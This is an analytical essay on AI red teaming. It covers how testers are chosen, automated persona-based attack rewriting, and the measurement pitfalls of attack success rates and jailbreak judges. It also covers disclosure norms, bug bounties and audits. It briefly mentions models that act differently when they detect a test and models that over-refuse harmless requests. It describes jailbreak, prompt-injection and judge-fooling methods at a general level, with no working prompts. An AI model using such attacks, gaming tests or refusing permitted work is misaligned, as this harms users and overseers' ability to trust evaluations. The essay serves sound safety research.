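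Eleven people can show that a kind of harm exists, which is a good reason to invite them, but they can't show how common it is. They also can't speak for Hindus, Buddhists or people without a religion, and religious leaders may disagree with members of their own congregations. Even with a larger workshop, a developer would still have to decide whose view of mourning its chatbot should follow.

Few red teams seem to include experts from outside computer science. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), which is based partly on interviews with 22 practitioners, reports that none of them had worked with such experts on red teaming language models. OpenAI and NVIDIA do use outside experts, so the interviewees may not be typical of large developers. One interviewee nevertheless said that classifying harm often requires knowledge of the subject.

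### Personas in place of people

It is cheaper to have a program imitate different people than to recruit them. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) gave an automated attacker personas, which are short descriptions of invented people. Some were specialists, such as a political strategist, and others were ordinary users, such as a yoga instructor. The program rewrote a harmful request as that person might phrase it. It could also generate a new persona for each request, score how well the old and new personas suited the request, and keep the better one.

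Across six target models, attacks that used personas succeeded more often than those from RainbowPlus, a leading automated method, and were no less varied. The size of the gain depended on the persona and on how the program used it.

Personas can't replace human testers, however. An earlier paper from the project, *PersonaTeaming* (2025), warns that personas are far from capturing real expertise and experience and can be stereotypical. A model can describe a stay-at-home mother only from its training text, which may include the prejudices that a red team hopes to find. Personas are useful for varying the wording of attacks, but they are poor evidence of what real mothers would notice or object to.

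Personas may be more useful as an aid to human testers. Deng and colleagues built a tool in which testers write their own personas and a model suggests attacks, and tried it with 11 industry practitioners. The suggestions encouraged them to try ideas they wouldn't have had themselves, even when they didn't follow the suggestions closely.

Some of the 11 human participants wrote a persona as "I" and others as "she" or "he". Those who wrote as "I" were more reluctant to push a conversation towards harm. This is only a hint, because the group was small and the participants chose the form themselves, but it suggests that a small change in wording can affect how far a red teamer is willing to go. It also creates a dilemma for employers, because writing in the third person may protect testers from identifying with the role but also make it easier for them to produce something cruel.

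### Talented, representative or repeatable?

Security engineers, social scientists and developers want different things from a group of testers. A security engineer wants the most talented attackers she can get. If only one of 500 contestants can break a defence, a random sample of 50 would leave that person out nine times in ten. If she is protecting a bank, her best attacker doesn't need to resemble the bank's customers, because fraudsters don't resemble them either.

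A social scientist asks whom the testers represent. Singh and colleagues ask who gets to define a model's behaviour as a problem, and they ask of public involvement, "Is the public an object being secured, or a resource being used?" If the bank's red team is eight young engineers, its report will reflect what young engineers think is harmful.

A representative sample can still hide a problem that mostly affects a small group. Suppose a group that makes up 5% of customers finds 60% of certain answers insulting, while everyone else objects to 10%. The average is only 12.5% (0.05 × 60 + 0.95 × 10), and a random sample of 100 customers would include only about five people from the group. To find the difference, the bank should recruit many more of them than their share of customers. Weidinger and colleagues aimed for even numbers across groups for this reason, so their testers were suitable for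 comparing groups but not for estimating what the average American thinks.

Developers need to repeat a test to find out whether a new version of a model is better than the last, and fixed instructions make this possible. But Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may find it harder to use their expertise when they have to follow a script, and suggest giving them the instructions as a starting point instead. If each specialist then takes a different approach, the results are harder to compare with those of the next exercise.

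| Purpose | Testers | Instructions | What the test is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a way in before a criminal does | A few very skilled attackers | A goal and rules of engagement, with a free choice of method | Harm to customers who aren't attacking anything |
| Learn who could be hurt, and how | People from affected groups and experts in the subject, with enough of each to compare | Groups and subjects to cover, with room to explain each judgement | Attacks that need technical skill |
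| Estimate how often customers meet a problem | A random sample of customers | Ordinary tasks | Rare failures |
| Compare two versions of a model | The same testers, or similar ones | Identical each time | Failures that nobody thought to include |

The bank could do most of this in sequence. It would first let skilled attackers and a varied group of customers search freely, then turn what they found into fixed instructions for similar testers to follow after every update. It would need to repeat the free search with new people from time to time, because its regular testers would have learned where to look.

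## What does an attack success rate measure?

Suppose the bank's red team sends the chatbot the same attacks after every update, and after the latest update it reports an attack success rate of 2%. This is the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful. But "an attack" can mean either one message or a series of attempts at the same goal, and the same chatbot could have a success rate of 2% under the first definition and 64% under the second.

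### One attempt or fifty?

If each of 100 requests that the chatbot should refuse has a 0.02 probability of succeeding on each attempt, a team that sends each request once will see about two successes and report a rate of about 2%. Another team sends each request 50 times and counts it as a success if any attempt works. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all 50 fail is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so this team reports a rate of about 64%. Both rates are correct, but they measure success over different numbers of attempts.

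An average success rate also doesn't show how the risk is spread across requests. Suppose each attempt has a 0.04 probability of success for half of the requests and never succeeds for the other half. The average success rate for single attempts is still 2%. With 50 attempts per request, each request in the vulnerable half has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.96^50), so about 44% of all requests are expected to succeed at least once.

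| Attempts per request | Every request succeeds 2% of the time | Half succeed 4% of the time, half never |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 9% |
| 50 | 64% | 44% |
| 400 | Over 99% | 50% |

The right number of attempts depends on the threat model. One attempt is reasonable for a customer who stumbles on a problem, and 400 for a fraudster who uses a program to send requests. If the bank locks an account after five refused requests, the fraudster's success rate falls from over 99% to about 10% per account, although the model itself has not changed. Real attempts may also not be independent, because an attacker who learns from each reply does better than one who repeats the same request.

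### Comparing like with like

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Alexandra Chouldechova, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft ask when it makes sense to compare two attack success rates. They draw on measurement theory, which social scientists use for things nobody can observe directly, such as how democratic a country is. The theory separates the broad idea people have in mind, a precise definition of it, the instrument meant to measure it, and the numbers the instrument produces.

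Safety is a broad idea, so a researcher has to define it before anyone can check whether her list of harmful requests and her judge measure the right thing. A precise definition can still be a bad one. The Microsoft researchers point out that someone could define an undesirable answer as one that contains the word "hibiscus".

For jailbreaks, they say the definition should state what counts as success, which goals attackers have and how common each goal is, and the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows and can do. Two rates are then comparable if it makes sense to compare the quantities they estimate (conceptual coherence) and if each rate estimates its quantity accurately (measurement validity). A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would lack conceptual coherence, and adding patients wouldn't fix that.

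Chouldechova and colleagues found a mistake of this kind in a published comparison of two jailbreak methods. The newer method, which varies the settings that control how a model picks its words, succeeded with 89% of requests. The older one, which adds a calculated string of characters to the request, succeeded with 31%. But the newer method used 392 answers to each request and the older method used one. A program then picked the most promising of the 392. Even a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 independent attempts about 98% of the time.

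They then repeated part of the experiment with 100 requests, collecting 49 answers to each request at every setting. The success rate for single attempts stayed at about 20% for all but the most random settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose as the settings became more random. Many requests had become less likely to succeed, while others that had almost never succeeded now did so occasionally, which was often enough to show up in 49 attempts.

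Repeating a plain request many times can work about as well as a sophisticated jailbreak. Another study tried each of 17 jailbreak methods about 50 times per request but sent the plain requests, with no jailbreak, only once. Against one version of Llama 2, the plain requests succeeded 31% of the time and the best jailbreak 88%. When the Microsoft researchers sent the plain requests 50 times each, with the model's output set to be very random, 83% succeeded at least once. They used a different judge, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. Still, most of the best method's apparent advantage could have come from repetition, and many of the other methods scored below 60%.

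The requests in the same study also lacked measurement validity. All 160 were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, but one in the "adult content" category asked for tips on using dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy. They judged that answering one would clearly violate the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline, often because they asked only whether the model could do something. The study had reported a success rate of over 80% in this category as evidence that jailbreaks defeated OpenAI's ban, but a model hasn't failed when it answers a harmless question that the dataset labels as a violation.

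### When the judge is wrong

These examples assume that the judge correctly identifies which attacks succeed. False positives, which are failed attacks that the judge counts as successful, matter most when real successes are rare.

Suppose the bank's researcher makes 10,000 attempts, of which 100 succeed. Her judge correctly flags 90 of the 100 successes and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 failures, which is 495. It classifies about 95% of the answers correctly, but it flags 585 as successes, so the measured success rate is 5.9% instead of 1%. Only about 15% of the flagged answers are real successes.

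She then retrains the chatbot and halves the number of real successes to 50. The judge finds 45 of them but also counts about 498 failed attacks as successes, so the reported rate falls only from 5.9% to 5.4%. She might wrongly conclude that the retraining hardly made a difference.

If she knows the judge's error rates, she can correct for them. The reported rate equals the true rate times the share of real successes that the judge catches, plus the rate of real failures times the share that it wrongly flags. Solving for the true rate gives (5.85% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%), which is 1%. This correction is fragile. If the judge wrongly flags 4% of failures instead of 5%, the same reported rate implies a true rate of about 2.2%. With successes this rare, she would do better to have people read the 585 flagged answers, and a sample of the others to see how many successes the judge misses.

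False positives also build up over repeated attempts. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of failures has about a 39% chance of flagging at least one of 50 failed attempts (1 − 0.99^50). In a comparison described in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an attack that relies on many attempts had the highest success rate. Its rate became the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are real successes. This correction removes false positives but doesn't add back the successes that the judge missed.

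A judge can also make different kinds of mistake on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which the true success rate is 50% for each of two models and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly, but the reported rates are 46% and 60%. For the second model, those figures imply that the judge catches 90% of successes but wrongly counts 30% of failures as successes. The researchers also cite a case in which two judges ranked two real models in opposite orders. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT-based judge gave 64% and 36%.

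Automated judges can be misled. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges' verdicts with people's majority verdicts on 596 answers, then tried to mislead the judges. Adding innocent-looking text around the unchanged harmful text made general chat models acting as judges change their verdicts between 57% and 100% of the time. A classifier trained for the job changed at most 6.7% of its verdicts, but an attack that used its internal numbers reversed 21 of 30 of the classifier's confident verdicts. Mistakes like these make a model look safer than it is. The paper recommends that researchers report how well their judge agrees with people and try to fool it before relying on it.

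Even with a perfect judge, an attack success rate depends on how partial successes are counted. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), which compares six judging methods, counts them as successes. A researcher who counted them as failures would report a lower rate from the same answers. The paper also uses a judge model without the usual restrictions, because an ordinary model may refuse to grade harmful text.

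### Where the requests come from

Many researchers take their requests from shared datasets, so the people who build these datasets help decide what a success rate measures. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, by Adriana Alvarado Garcia, Ruyuan Wan and colleagues, reports interviews with 22 people who had built or reused such a dataset. The team invited 76 people, starting with those whose work had the most downloads and citations. Of the 22 interviewed, 15 were doctoral students, only three worked in industry, and all had a background in computer science. The study is therefore a better guide to published research than to what happens inside companies.

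Twenty of the interviewees saw red teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts. They wanted to find many different failures efficiently, and the attack success rate was one of their main measures. The other two saw red teaming as detecting bad content and compared their results with labels people had agreed on beforehand. A search can turn up something nobody expected, but the searcher still has to decide whether it is harmful.

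Ten of the 22 reused existing datasets, and usually adopted the datasets' definitions of harm too. Reuse lets researchers compare a new method with older ones on the same requests, but it also passes on old mistakes and gaps. One interviewee found that most of the harmful actions in a well-known dataset were rewordings of one another. If 80 of 100 requests are versions of the same request, the success rate mostly measures how the model handles that request. Another interviewee deleted 100 copyright requests from a dataset because he disagreed with their labels.

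Choosing what to include also means ranking harms. One researcher focused on illegal advice because it seemed the "most important and most straightforward" category, and considered fake news about celebrities less severe. Another, building a dataset about stigma, asked people and read papers, then kept the stigmas that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States.

Judging success was often difficult. Interviewees weren't sure whether printing a song's lyrics violated copyright, or how to count an answer that began with a refusal but then gave the harmful information. Some answers, such as made-up instructions for a weapon, looked dangerous but were useless. One interviewee, a researcher, struggled with questions about a drug whose legal status differed between his home country and the country where he worked.

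Most interviewees trusted people more than programs to make these decisions, but programs did much of the judging because there was so much to read. One interviewee had run a competition that produced more than two million conversations. Eight had people check at least some answers, and most had no particular criteria for choosing the checkers. Nineteen of the 22 studied only single messages, so their rates don't cover harm that emerges over a long conversation.

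Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that people doing this work neglect context and rarely ask who is at risk. The interviews support that conclusion for the people interviewed, but they can't show how much the neglect changes the results. To find out, researchers could have several groups of people label the same answers, then calculate a success rate from each group's labels.

### Three readings of one result

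Suppose the bank's red team makes 300 attempts to get information about other customers, and six succeed. In five of these, the chatbot confirms that a named person has an account. In the sixth, it lists a customer's recent payments.

The security engineer goes straight to the list of payments. If she can reproduce the leak, the finding is severe, and would be even if it had taken 30,000 attempts. The repair is also the same whatever the rate: the payments software must check who is asking. She is right to ignore the rate when one success does serious damage and an attacker can keep trying. For a small loss, such as a wrongly waived £2 fee, the bank needs to know how often it happens before deciding whether a repair is worth the cost.

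The machine-learning researcher remembers that 12 of 300 attempts succeeded against the previous version, and wants to know whether the update helped. If the two versions were equally vulnerable, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the drop from 4% to 2% about one time in seven. With the same percentages but 3,000 attempts on each version, chance would no longer plausibly explain the drop. She needs the rate whenever someone has to choose between versions or check a repair. The comparison works only if the requests, number of attempts, judge and instructions to testers stay the same, since wording alone may shift the result.

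The social scientist asks what "information about other customers" means. If confirming that someone has an account doesn't count, the rate is 0.3%, not 2%. Most customers might not mind, but a woman hiding from a violent former husband could be in danger if he learned that she banked at a local branch. Until the bank decides whether to count these cases, nobody outside the team can interpret the number. His question matters most where people disagree about what is harmful, which is much of the field. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) sorted 104 research papers by the risks they studied. Of these, 69 dealt only with risks people disagree about, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with risks people agree about, such as leaks of private data. The bank's example suggests that even a leak of private data needs a definition.

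The bank can act on all three readings. It should first stop the payments leak, without waiting for a better estimate or an agreed definition. It should then settle the definition before measuring the next version, because a rate based on a new definition can't be compared with the old rate unless someone judges the old answers again.

### Refusing too much

An attack success rate measures how often attackers get harmful answers from a model, but not how often the model needlessly refuses other users. Feffer and colleagues cite research in which safety measures made models refuse to say where to buy a can of Coke.

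Suppose one in every 1,000 requests to the bank's chatbot is an attack. In 100,000 requests there are 100 attacks, and a new filter that cuts the success rate from 2% to 1% prevents one success. If the filter also refuses an extra 3% of honest requests, that is about 3,000 more refusals. This might be a good trade if the prevented attack would have emptied someone's account, but a bad one if it would only have produced a rude message.

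Scale AI met a similar problem in computer security, where defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. In September 2026 the company tried 1,849 prompts on six models. Oathout and colleagues report that the most permissive model, which anyone can download, gave usable help with an attack 44% of the time, while the two strictest did so less than 1% of the time. Such a low rate could mean that a model recognises attackers or just that it refuses most security questions. To tell the difference, the company writes requests on the same topic in four ways and checks whether a model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

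### The charge of "security theater"

Security theater is a display of security that reassures people without protecting them much. The best-known use of the term to criticize AI red teaming comes from Feffer and colleagues. They accept that red teaming is valuable and that companies may do it well in private, but they say that presenting it as a cure for every risk would "verge on security theater".

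Besides the research papers, they examined six public exercises, including Microsoft's tests of Bing Chat, OpenAI's of GPT-4 and the 2023 DEF CON contest. All six exposed problems, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Organisers published examples of the harmful behaviour for only half of the exercises, and none gave the full cost. It was often hard to tell whether anyone had adequately fixed the flaws. The researchers warn that red teaming could become "approval-stamping", in which a company announces that it has tested a model but doesn't say what it found or fixed.

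The same six cases also provide the best evidence on the other side, because in each, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. Six publicly reported exercises are also a small and unusual sample, and practice may have changed since. NVIDIA's stated policy of postponing releases suggests that it has, though outsiders have no evidence of this beyond the company's own statement.

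Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft acknowledge "a healthy dose of skepticism" about red teaming and answer it with cases in which they attacked whole products as a real adversary would. Their discovery of the outdated video component is a good answer because it led the developers to replace the component, which made the product safer. It doesn't refute the 2024 paper, which acknowledged that good work might be done in private. Majumdar and colleagues largely agree with the critics and call red teaming only a small part of the tools AI needs.

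The charge that red teaming is theatre is fair when a company offers the testing itself as proof of safety. A reader can check by asking whether any result could have changed what the company did. Even excellent red teaming could be theatre if the bank had already announced the launch date and had nobody available to make repairs.

### What a failed attack can show

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, disagrees with some critics who go further and conclude that safety tests are close to worthless. Kaur calculates that a chatbot that gave a harmful answer to 1% of prompts would get through 299 independent prompts without a failure less than 5% of the time (0.99^299). A clean result from 299 prompts is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 1%.

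By the same standard, showing that a rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 prompts, and showing that it is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000. AdvBench, a widely used dataset, has 520. Datasets of this size can support claims about common failures but provide almost no evidence about rare, catastrophic ones.

Kaur also claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. She compares a model that fails 1% of the time with one that fails 0.5% of the time, using 520 prompts, and finds that a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as exactly one failure. This is correct but easy to misread, because both results are evidence for the better model. The worse model would fail about five times on average, and the better one between two and three times. When the rates are ten times lower, a single failure is evidence for the worse model, and it is stronger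 evidence than a clean result.

Whether a model can produce a certain output at all is a different question. As with Karger and Schell's tiger teams, one success is enough to show that it can, but the question stays open however many attempts fail. Chouldechova and colleagues compare such examples to an "existence proof" and exempt red teaming that looks for them from most of their criticism.

The calculation also depends on assumptions that red teams often can't meet. The prompts have to be independent, which 299 rewordings of one attack are not. They also have to resemble the prompts the model will receive in use. The model has to pass because it is safe, not because its developer trained it on the same prompts or because it behaves differently when it detects a test. Attackers can also keep trying after the red team has stopped.

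A failed attack by a skilled team can be much stronger evidence of safety than a failed prompt. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. It is nine times as likely to fail against a safe model as against an unsafe one, and a passive test at a failure rate of one in 1,000 would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence. If the campaign succeeds against 90% of both kinds, its failure is no evidence either way. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't make a method a good test of safety, because the method may succeed against safe models as often as unsafe ones.

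These percentages are invented, and few organisations know the real ones for their own red teams. The bank could estimate them by planting known flaws in some copies of its chatbot, carefully repairing others, and asking the team to attack them all without telling it which are which. If the team finds nine of every ten planted flaws and then finds nothing in the real product, the bank has good reason to believe that the product has no flaws of those kinds, but it has learned much less about kinds it did not plant.

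## Who may test, and who should be told what they find?

A bank that hires a red team decides who attacks its chatbot and who reads the report. It has no such control when a customer discovers by accident that the chatbot obeys instructions in payment references. If she sends herself another payment to confirm the flaw, she may break the bank's terms of use. She also has to work out whom to tell, how long to keep quiet, and whether she can ever write about it. Software companies and the people who find flaws in their products argued over the same questions for years before they reached a compromise.

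### How people report software flaws

The compromise is coordinated disclosure with a deadline. The researcher reports a flaw privately and keeps the details secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*). The company repairs the flaw, and the researcher then publishes. The deadline gives the company a reason to act, because it can't keep the flaw secret by ignoring the report.

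Some flaws affect many companies at once. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has received reports of such flaws, arranged repairs with the affected companies, and then published advisories. It can also give a flaw a public identifier, so that users of the faulty component can tell whether a warning applies to them.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) cites earlier studies in which paying bug bounties brought in more reports, often for less than companies spend on their own security work.

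Researchers also need legal protection. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get round technical locks on copyrighted work. Some companies therefore offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow published rules. The promise doesn't bind prosecutors, but in 2022 the US Department of Justice adopted a policy that "good-faith security research should not be charged".

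Publishing a flaw can help criminals, though few published flaws are known to be used in attacks. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, reports 1,061 software flaws that people found with the help of AI in the first half of 2026. Attackers are known to have used 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is about the rate for all flaws. But attacks are coming sooner after disclosure. Half of first attacks now come within 80 days, compared with 120 days a year earlier.

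### Why a jailbreak is harder to report

A jailbreak written for one company's model often works on others, but each company takes reports in its own way. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that their forms had 7 to 53 fields. Only three allowed anonymous reports. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

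A shared flaw also makes it harder to set a deadline. Suppose a jailbreak works on models from four developers, and each has an 80% chance of repairing it within 90 days. If they work independently, there is only about a 41% chance (0.8^4) that all four will be ready when the researcher publishes on day 90. But a researcher who waits for all four lets the slowest developer delay publication indefinitely.

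It isn't always clear when a repair is finished, either, since further training usually makes an attack succeed less often without ruling it out. Developers could call a jailbreak fixed once its success rate falls below a threshold, but a threshold that is too high hides real risks. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* criticises OpenAI for requiring that attacks reported to its safety bounty work at least half of the time. The fraudulent email to the furniture shop, which worked in 3 runs out of 100, wouldn't meet that standard, although it could still cost the shop money. OpenAI's rules do accept less reliable attacks with serious consequences, but the researcher has to prove that the result wasn't a fluke.

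Published jailbreaks are also easier to misuse than published software flaws. A criminal may have to write a program to exploit a software flaw, but he can simply paste a jailbreak into a chat window. The 1.3% figure for software is therefore a poor guide to how often people would misuse published jailbreaks.

Reports of harm without an attacker are the hardest to direct to the right recipient. No one had attacked the bank's chatbot when it explained to a gambler how to increase his overdraft. The bank wrote the chatbot's instructions and another company trained the model, so each could reasonably send the report to the other. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed extending coordinated disclosure to such flaws, which people had been reporting with no agreed process.

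Piao and colleagues studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Among the policies that dealt with AI, 71% accepted reports of prompt injections, but only 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks and 17% accepted reports of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Yet most of the 320 public incidents that the researchers linked to these companies concerned harmful or false content.

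Red teamers may also come across material that is illegal to possess whatever their motive, such as images of child sexual abuse. Only one of the 12 reporting systems in the *FLARE-AI* comparison had instructions for what to do in that case.

### The proposal for a safe harbour

In 2024, leading developers' terms of service prohibited most of what a red teamer does. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing work in the public interest. Midjourney repeatedly suspended one artist's account without warning while he was investigating whether its image generator copied existing pictures. Companies' existing safe harbours mostly covered traditional security issues, such as unauthorised access to accounts, and Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith.

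They proposed two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue anyone who tested its models in good faith and followed its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also try not to suspend these testers' accounts. Both would cover testing for anything the company's usage policy prohibits, including hate speech and false information as well as break-ins.

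Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals could not gain legal protection just by claiming to be researchers, because the protection depends on what people did, which a court can examine afterwards. Someone who used a jailbreak to defraud customers would have broken the rules and lost the protection. Judging conduct afterwards works less well for account suspensions, because a company has to decide while the harmful requests are still arriving. For these, Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profit organisations could vet researchers in advance and answer for any misuse, or that companies could run a transparent appeals process.

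Their evidence of a "chilling effect", in which researchers avoid useful work for fear of the consequences, comes from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. They acknowledge that this sample leaves out people who were deterred completely, so it can't show how much research companies prevented. But the restrictive terms were public, and OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper.

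The same researchers moved from legal protection to the practical side of reporting with their 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which covered the infrastructure and good practices that outsiders need to report flaws. In July 2026 they released FLARE-AI, a free tool that turns one set of answers into a report for every developer, coordinator and incident database concerned. It requires only six answers and shows further questions when they are relevant. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*, the tool connects to the CERT Coordination Center, whose experts review reports and arrange disclosure when they think it is justified. At its release, though, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations.

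### What developers accept now

OpenAI (2026) opened a public safety bounty in March for abuse and safety problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. The program excludes jailbreaks that only make a model use rude language or repeat what a search engine would find, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. In its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), Anthropic justifies paying outsiders by saying that jailbreaks could do more damage as models become more capable. In 2025 the company offered up to $25,000 for a jailbreak that worked across many dangerous requests, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025).

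Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave examined the programmes in August in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026). Barton-Cooper has found jailbreaks in several companies' models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. The table combines their account with the companies' pages and the institute's comparison.

| Developer | What outsiders can report | Main limits |
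|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Abuse and safety problems; jailbreaks that give help with weapons of mass destruction | Minor jailbreaks don't count; testers need approval for the weapons programme and must sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic | Jailbreaks that give help with weapons of mass destruction; cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Approval and a non-disclosure agreement for weapons; no payment for cyber |
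| Google | Several kinds of prompt attack, extraction of training data, theft of a model | Excludes jailbreaks, which users can only flag inside the product |
| Meta | Privacy and security flaws | Excludes jailbreaks |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | Security flaws | Sends reports about model behaviour to an email address |

Anthropic's cyber programme comes closest to coordinated disclosure. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The company set up the programme after the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak, days after the model's launch. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that this outside pressure explains why the cyber programme is much more open than the one for weapons. Another possible explanation is that a developer may have good reason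 to be stricter about biological weapons, since the worst outcome is so much worse. That could justify keeping the details secret, but not a ban on warning another developer.

### What happens to a report

Established testers do get developers to act on their findings. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, an update from FAR.AI, says the organisation's disclosures led OpenAI and Google to make fixes. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, a speaker describes two years of finding attacks, reporting them and helping leading developers fix them.

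Even so, Gleave says that developers dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for repairs and don't promise to act. People without his contacts can get a much weaker response. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of request, and included evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

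He and Gleave suggest that companies may ignore such reports for fear of lawsuits, because a record that a developer knew about a danger could help someone prove negligence. That is possible, but having too few staff to answer the reports would explain the silence just as well. Public counts of how many reports companies receive and answer, and how many of the reported problems they fix, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

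The bounties that do accept jailbreaks restrict what testers may disclose. Anthropic's bounty programme on weapons forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after it has fixed them, and OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, findings and communications. A tester who discovers that the same attack works on a third company's model might not be allowed to say so. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have an interest in better terms for testers, but the terms they quote support their complaint.

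### Publish or withhold?

Security researchers publish what they find because secrecy has often protected companies more than their customers. Developers' strongest reason for withholding findings is that publishing a jailbreak for weapons instructions would give it to attackers before anyone had repaired the model. Social scientists want to examine the methods behind a result, and Longpre and colleagues complain that outsiders mostly can't reproduce the results companies report from their own red teaming.

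These groups often want different parts of the same report. A criminal needs the exact wording of the attack. The bank, which builds on someone else's model, needs to know that a kind of attack exists and what it can reach, so it can add checks to its payments software. A social scientist needs the testers' instructions, the definition of harm, the number of attempts and the judge's error rates. The report can give the bank and the social scientist what they need without printing a working attack, although someone who wants to reproduce the result exactly would need confidential access to the prompts.

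Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend something similar. Their confidentiality agreements would cover harmful answers and full prompts, but testers could tell governments and other affected developers, and could describe the work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. In the longer run, they want an independent clearing house to receive reports, rate their severity by a common standard and publish how long each developer takes to fix flaws.

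A disclosure deadline makes less sense when nobody knows how to repair the flaw, because publishing the details then helps attackers without producing a fix. But complete silence would leave businesses trusting a model with money or private data, unaware of a flaw its developer knows about. The sensible course is to publish the weakness and its possible consequences but withhold the working attack for longer.

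The developer shouldn't be the only one to decide which details are dangerous, because outsiders can find it hard to tell dangerous findings from embarrassing ones. Excessive secrecy can also backfire. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate channels that pay well, someone might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

### An audit is a different job

The disclosure duty in the EU's AI Act requires developers to describe their own tests, but doesn't give outsiders a right to run theirs. California has begun to regulate the outsiders. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026.

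The first, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. The governor has ordered officials to open the register in 2027, and from 1 January 2029 only auditors on it may sell covered AI audits in California. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. The second, SB 813, creates a voluntary government credential for organisations that can show expertise in assessing AI risks. Neither law forces a developer to commission an audit, but SB 813 provides an incentive, since a court may consider an audit if someone sues over harm that a model caused.

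In these laws, an audit examines the controls and procedures a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor at the bank would check whether staff had assigned each red-team finding to a named person, retested the repair and recorded who approved the release, and might do all this without messaging the chatbot. A red teamer would try to make the chatbot reveal another customer's payments, and might never see those records. The bank could therefore pass the audit with an undiscovered flaw in its payment references, or withstand every attack despite keeping poor records. An audit should count as evidence that a product can resist attack only if the auditor also examined tests of that resistance.

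Other outside work falls between the two. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) uses "evaluation" for measuring what a model can do, assessing a company's safety procedures, and looking for bad behaviour, the only one of the three that is close to red teaming.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit "embedded evaluators", outside researchers who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could study how a model was trained and what it did during internal use, which nobody can learn just by chatting with the model. Later that month, six companies promised independent evaluation as part of a White House accord, but the accord is voluntary and has no details on how evaluators should work.

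The disagreement soon turned to publication. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported in October, citing two unnamed people, that Anthropic and OpenAI had nevertheless sought strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to remove only confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

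The report on the Hugging Face break-in shows how access can affect what investigators write even when they control their conclusions. METR and Redwood Research stood by their findings, but they told Reuters that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

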